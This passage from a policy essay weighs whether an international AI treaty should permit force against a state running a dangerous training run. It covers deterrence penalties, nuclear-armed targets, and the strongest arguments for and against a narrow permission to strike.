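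The penalty would deter this member only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was below about 0.2 percent. Deterring it at 1 percent would take a penalty above 202, and deterring it at any chance below 50 percent would take a penalty of 20,000, twice the value of preventing the catastrophe. No government would put that much in escrow. Worse, the calculation assumes that reviewers can expose a false claim half the time, and they could hardly ever do so for a claim about what an unfinished system would have done.

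This failure is specific to sincere believers. A government that only wants to damage a competitor, and gains 10 from doing so, still has reason to fear a penalty of 40, but it will describe itself as a sincere believer.

Penalties become more useful when reviewers attach them to claims they can check. Suppose the 1 percent figure combines a 50 percent chance that the training run exists with a 2 percent chance that such a run would be catastrophic, and the penalty now applies only if there was no run. A believer that attacks at once expects a benefit of 100 and a penalty of 0.5 × 0.5 × 40 = 10, which leaves 90. If it waits for an inspection, and the delay reduces the benefit by 5 percent, it gets 95 and avoids the penalty. It therefore waits, but without the penalty it would attack at once.

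The opportunist has the same incentive. Attacking at once is worth 10 − 10 = 0, while attacking only if an inspection finds the run is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. So a moderate penalty can give both kinds of government a reason to check the facts before attacking, but it can't stop a believer from attacking over a remote danger once an inspection has confirmed the run. Only a requirement for other states' approval could do that, and the MIRI draft doesn't include one.

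### Targets with nuclear weapons

The assumption that Norland has no nuclear weapons leaves out the countries most likely to build superintelligence. The United States leads in AI, and Finke puts China about seven months behind. Both have nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council.

Suppose an attack on a nuclear-armed state's data centre has a 5 percent chance of leading to a war that kills 200 million people. That is 10 million expected deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the attack saves lives on average only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. A reduction of 1 percentage point would prevent 80 million expected deaths, while one of 0.01 points would prevent 800,000. No hearing could establish which figure was nearer the truth. The state could also rebuild with better defences, so the attack would reduce the risk only as far as the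 delay itself did.

A scheme that in practice permits force only against weaker countries has the same fault as the duty to prevent. It would encourage governments that wanted advanced AI to acquire nuclear weapons first. Between nuclear powers, only the parts that help avoid an attack are worth keeping, such as inspections, a pause during a dispute and a fast way to explain an accident.

### The best case for force

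Supporters should defend only a narrow permission to use force. Suppose Norland has rejected an offer of AI services, refused to pause and turned inspectors away. Several intelligence services have independently confirmed the run. Russia has vetoed a Council mandate, but the panel has approved a limited operation, and the coalition cuts the power without killing anyone. The veto does not show that the project is safe. Norland's sovereignty protects its right to govern itself, but that does not seem to include a right to risk everyone else's lives. A later commission might reasonably call the operation illegal but legitimate, as one did with the intervention in Kosovo.

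To make such a case possible, the drafters would have to add a hearing and a vote to Article XII, with most of the votes held by countries outside the AI race. They would need a higher computation limit for force than for monitoring, since a model like DeepSeek-R1 does not justify an attack. Coalition members would also have to accept inspections and restrictions on their own strongest systems. A government that judged an emergency too urgent for a hearing could still act without the scheme's approval, but it would have to justify itself afterwards.

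### The best case against it

Opponents can accept all of this about Norland and still reject the permission, because governments would write the rule for a case with strong evidence and a bloodless operation, and then invoke it in cases with neither. No reviewer can refute the claim that justifies the attack, and any state losing the AI race would have a motive to make that claim. A successful operation could also lead the target to hide its next project better, as Iraq hid its enrichment programme after Osirak.

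This seems the stronger argument as long as the coalition judges its own evidence. The argument would weaken if states had used the panel for several years to settle disputes without force, and if the panel had sometimes ruled against the United States or China.

But a ban on force also needs better institutions. It would require chip controls tight enough to stop smugglers from supplying Norland, and remote switches on declared hardware. Defenders of the ban could also ask the permanent members to promise not to veto action when an independent panel has confirmed a prohibited run and the country responsible has refused to stop. Nobody can enforce that promise, and Buchanan and Keohane considered a similar pledge about atrocities highly unlikely. If the promise failed, defenders of the ban would have to accept the remaining risk, or leave a government to break the law openly and plead necessity,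 as Koh suggested. The plea would not make the attack lawful, but a panel with access to the evidence could still examine whether the plea was honest.
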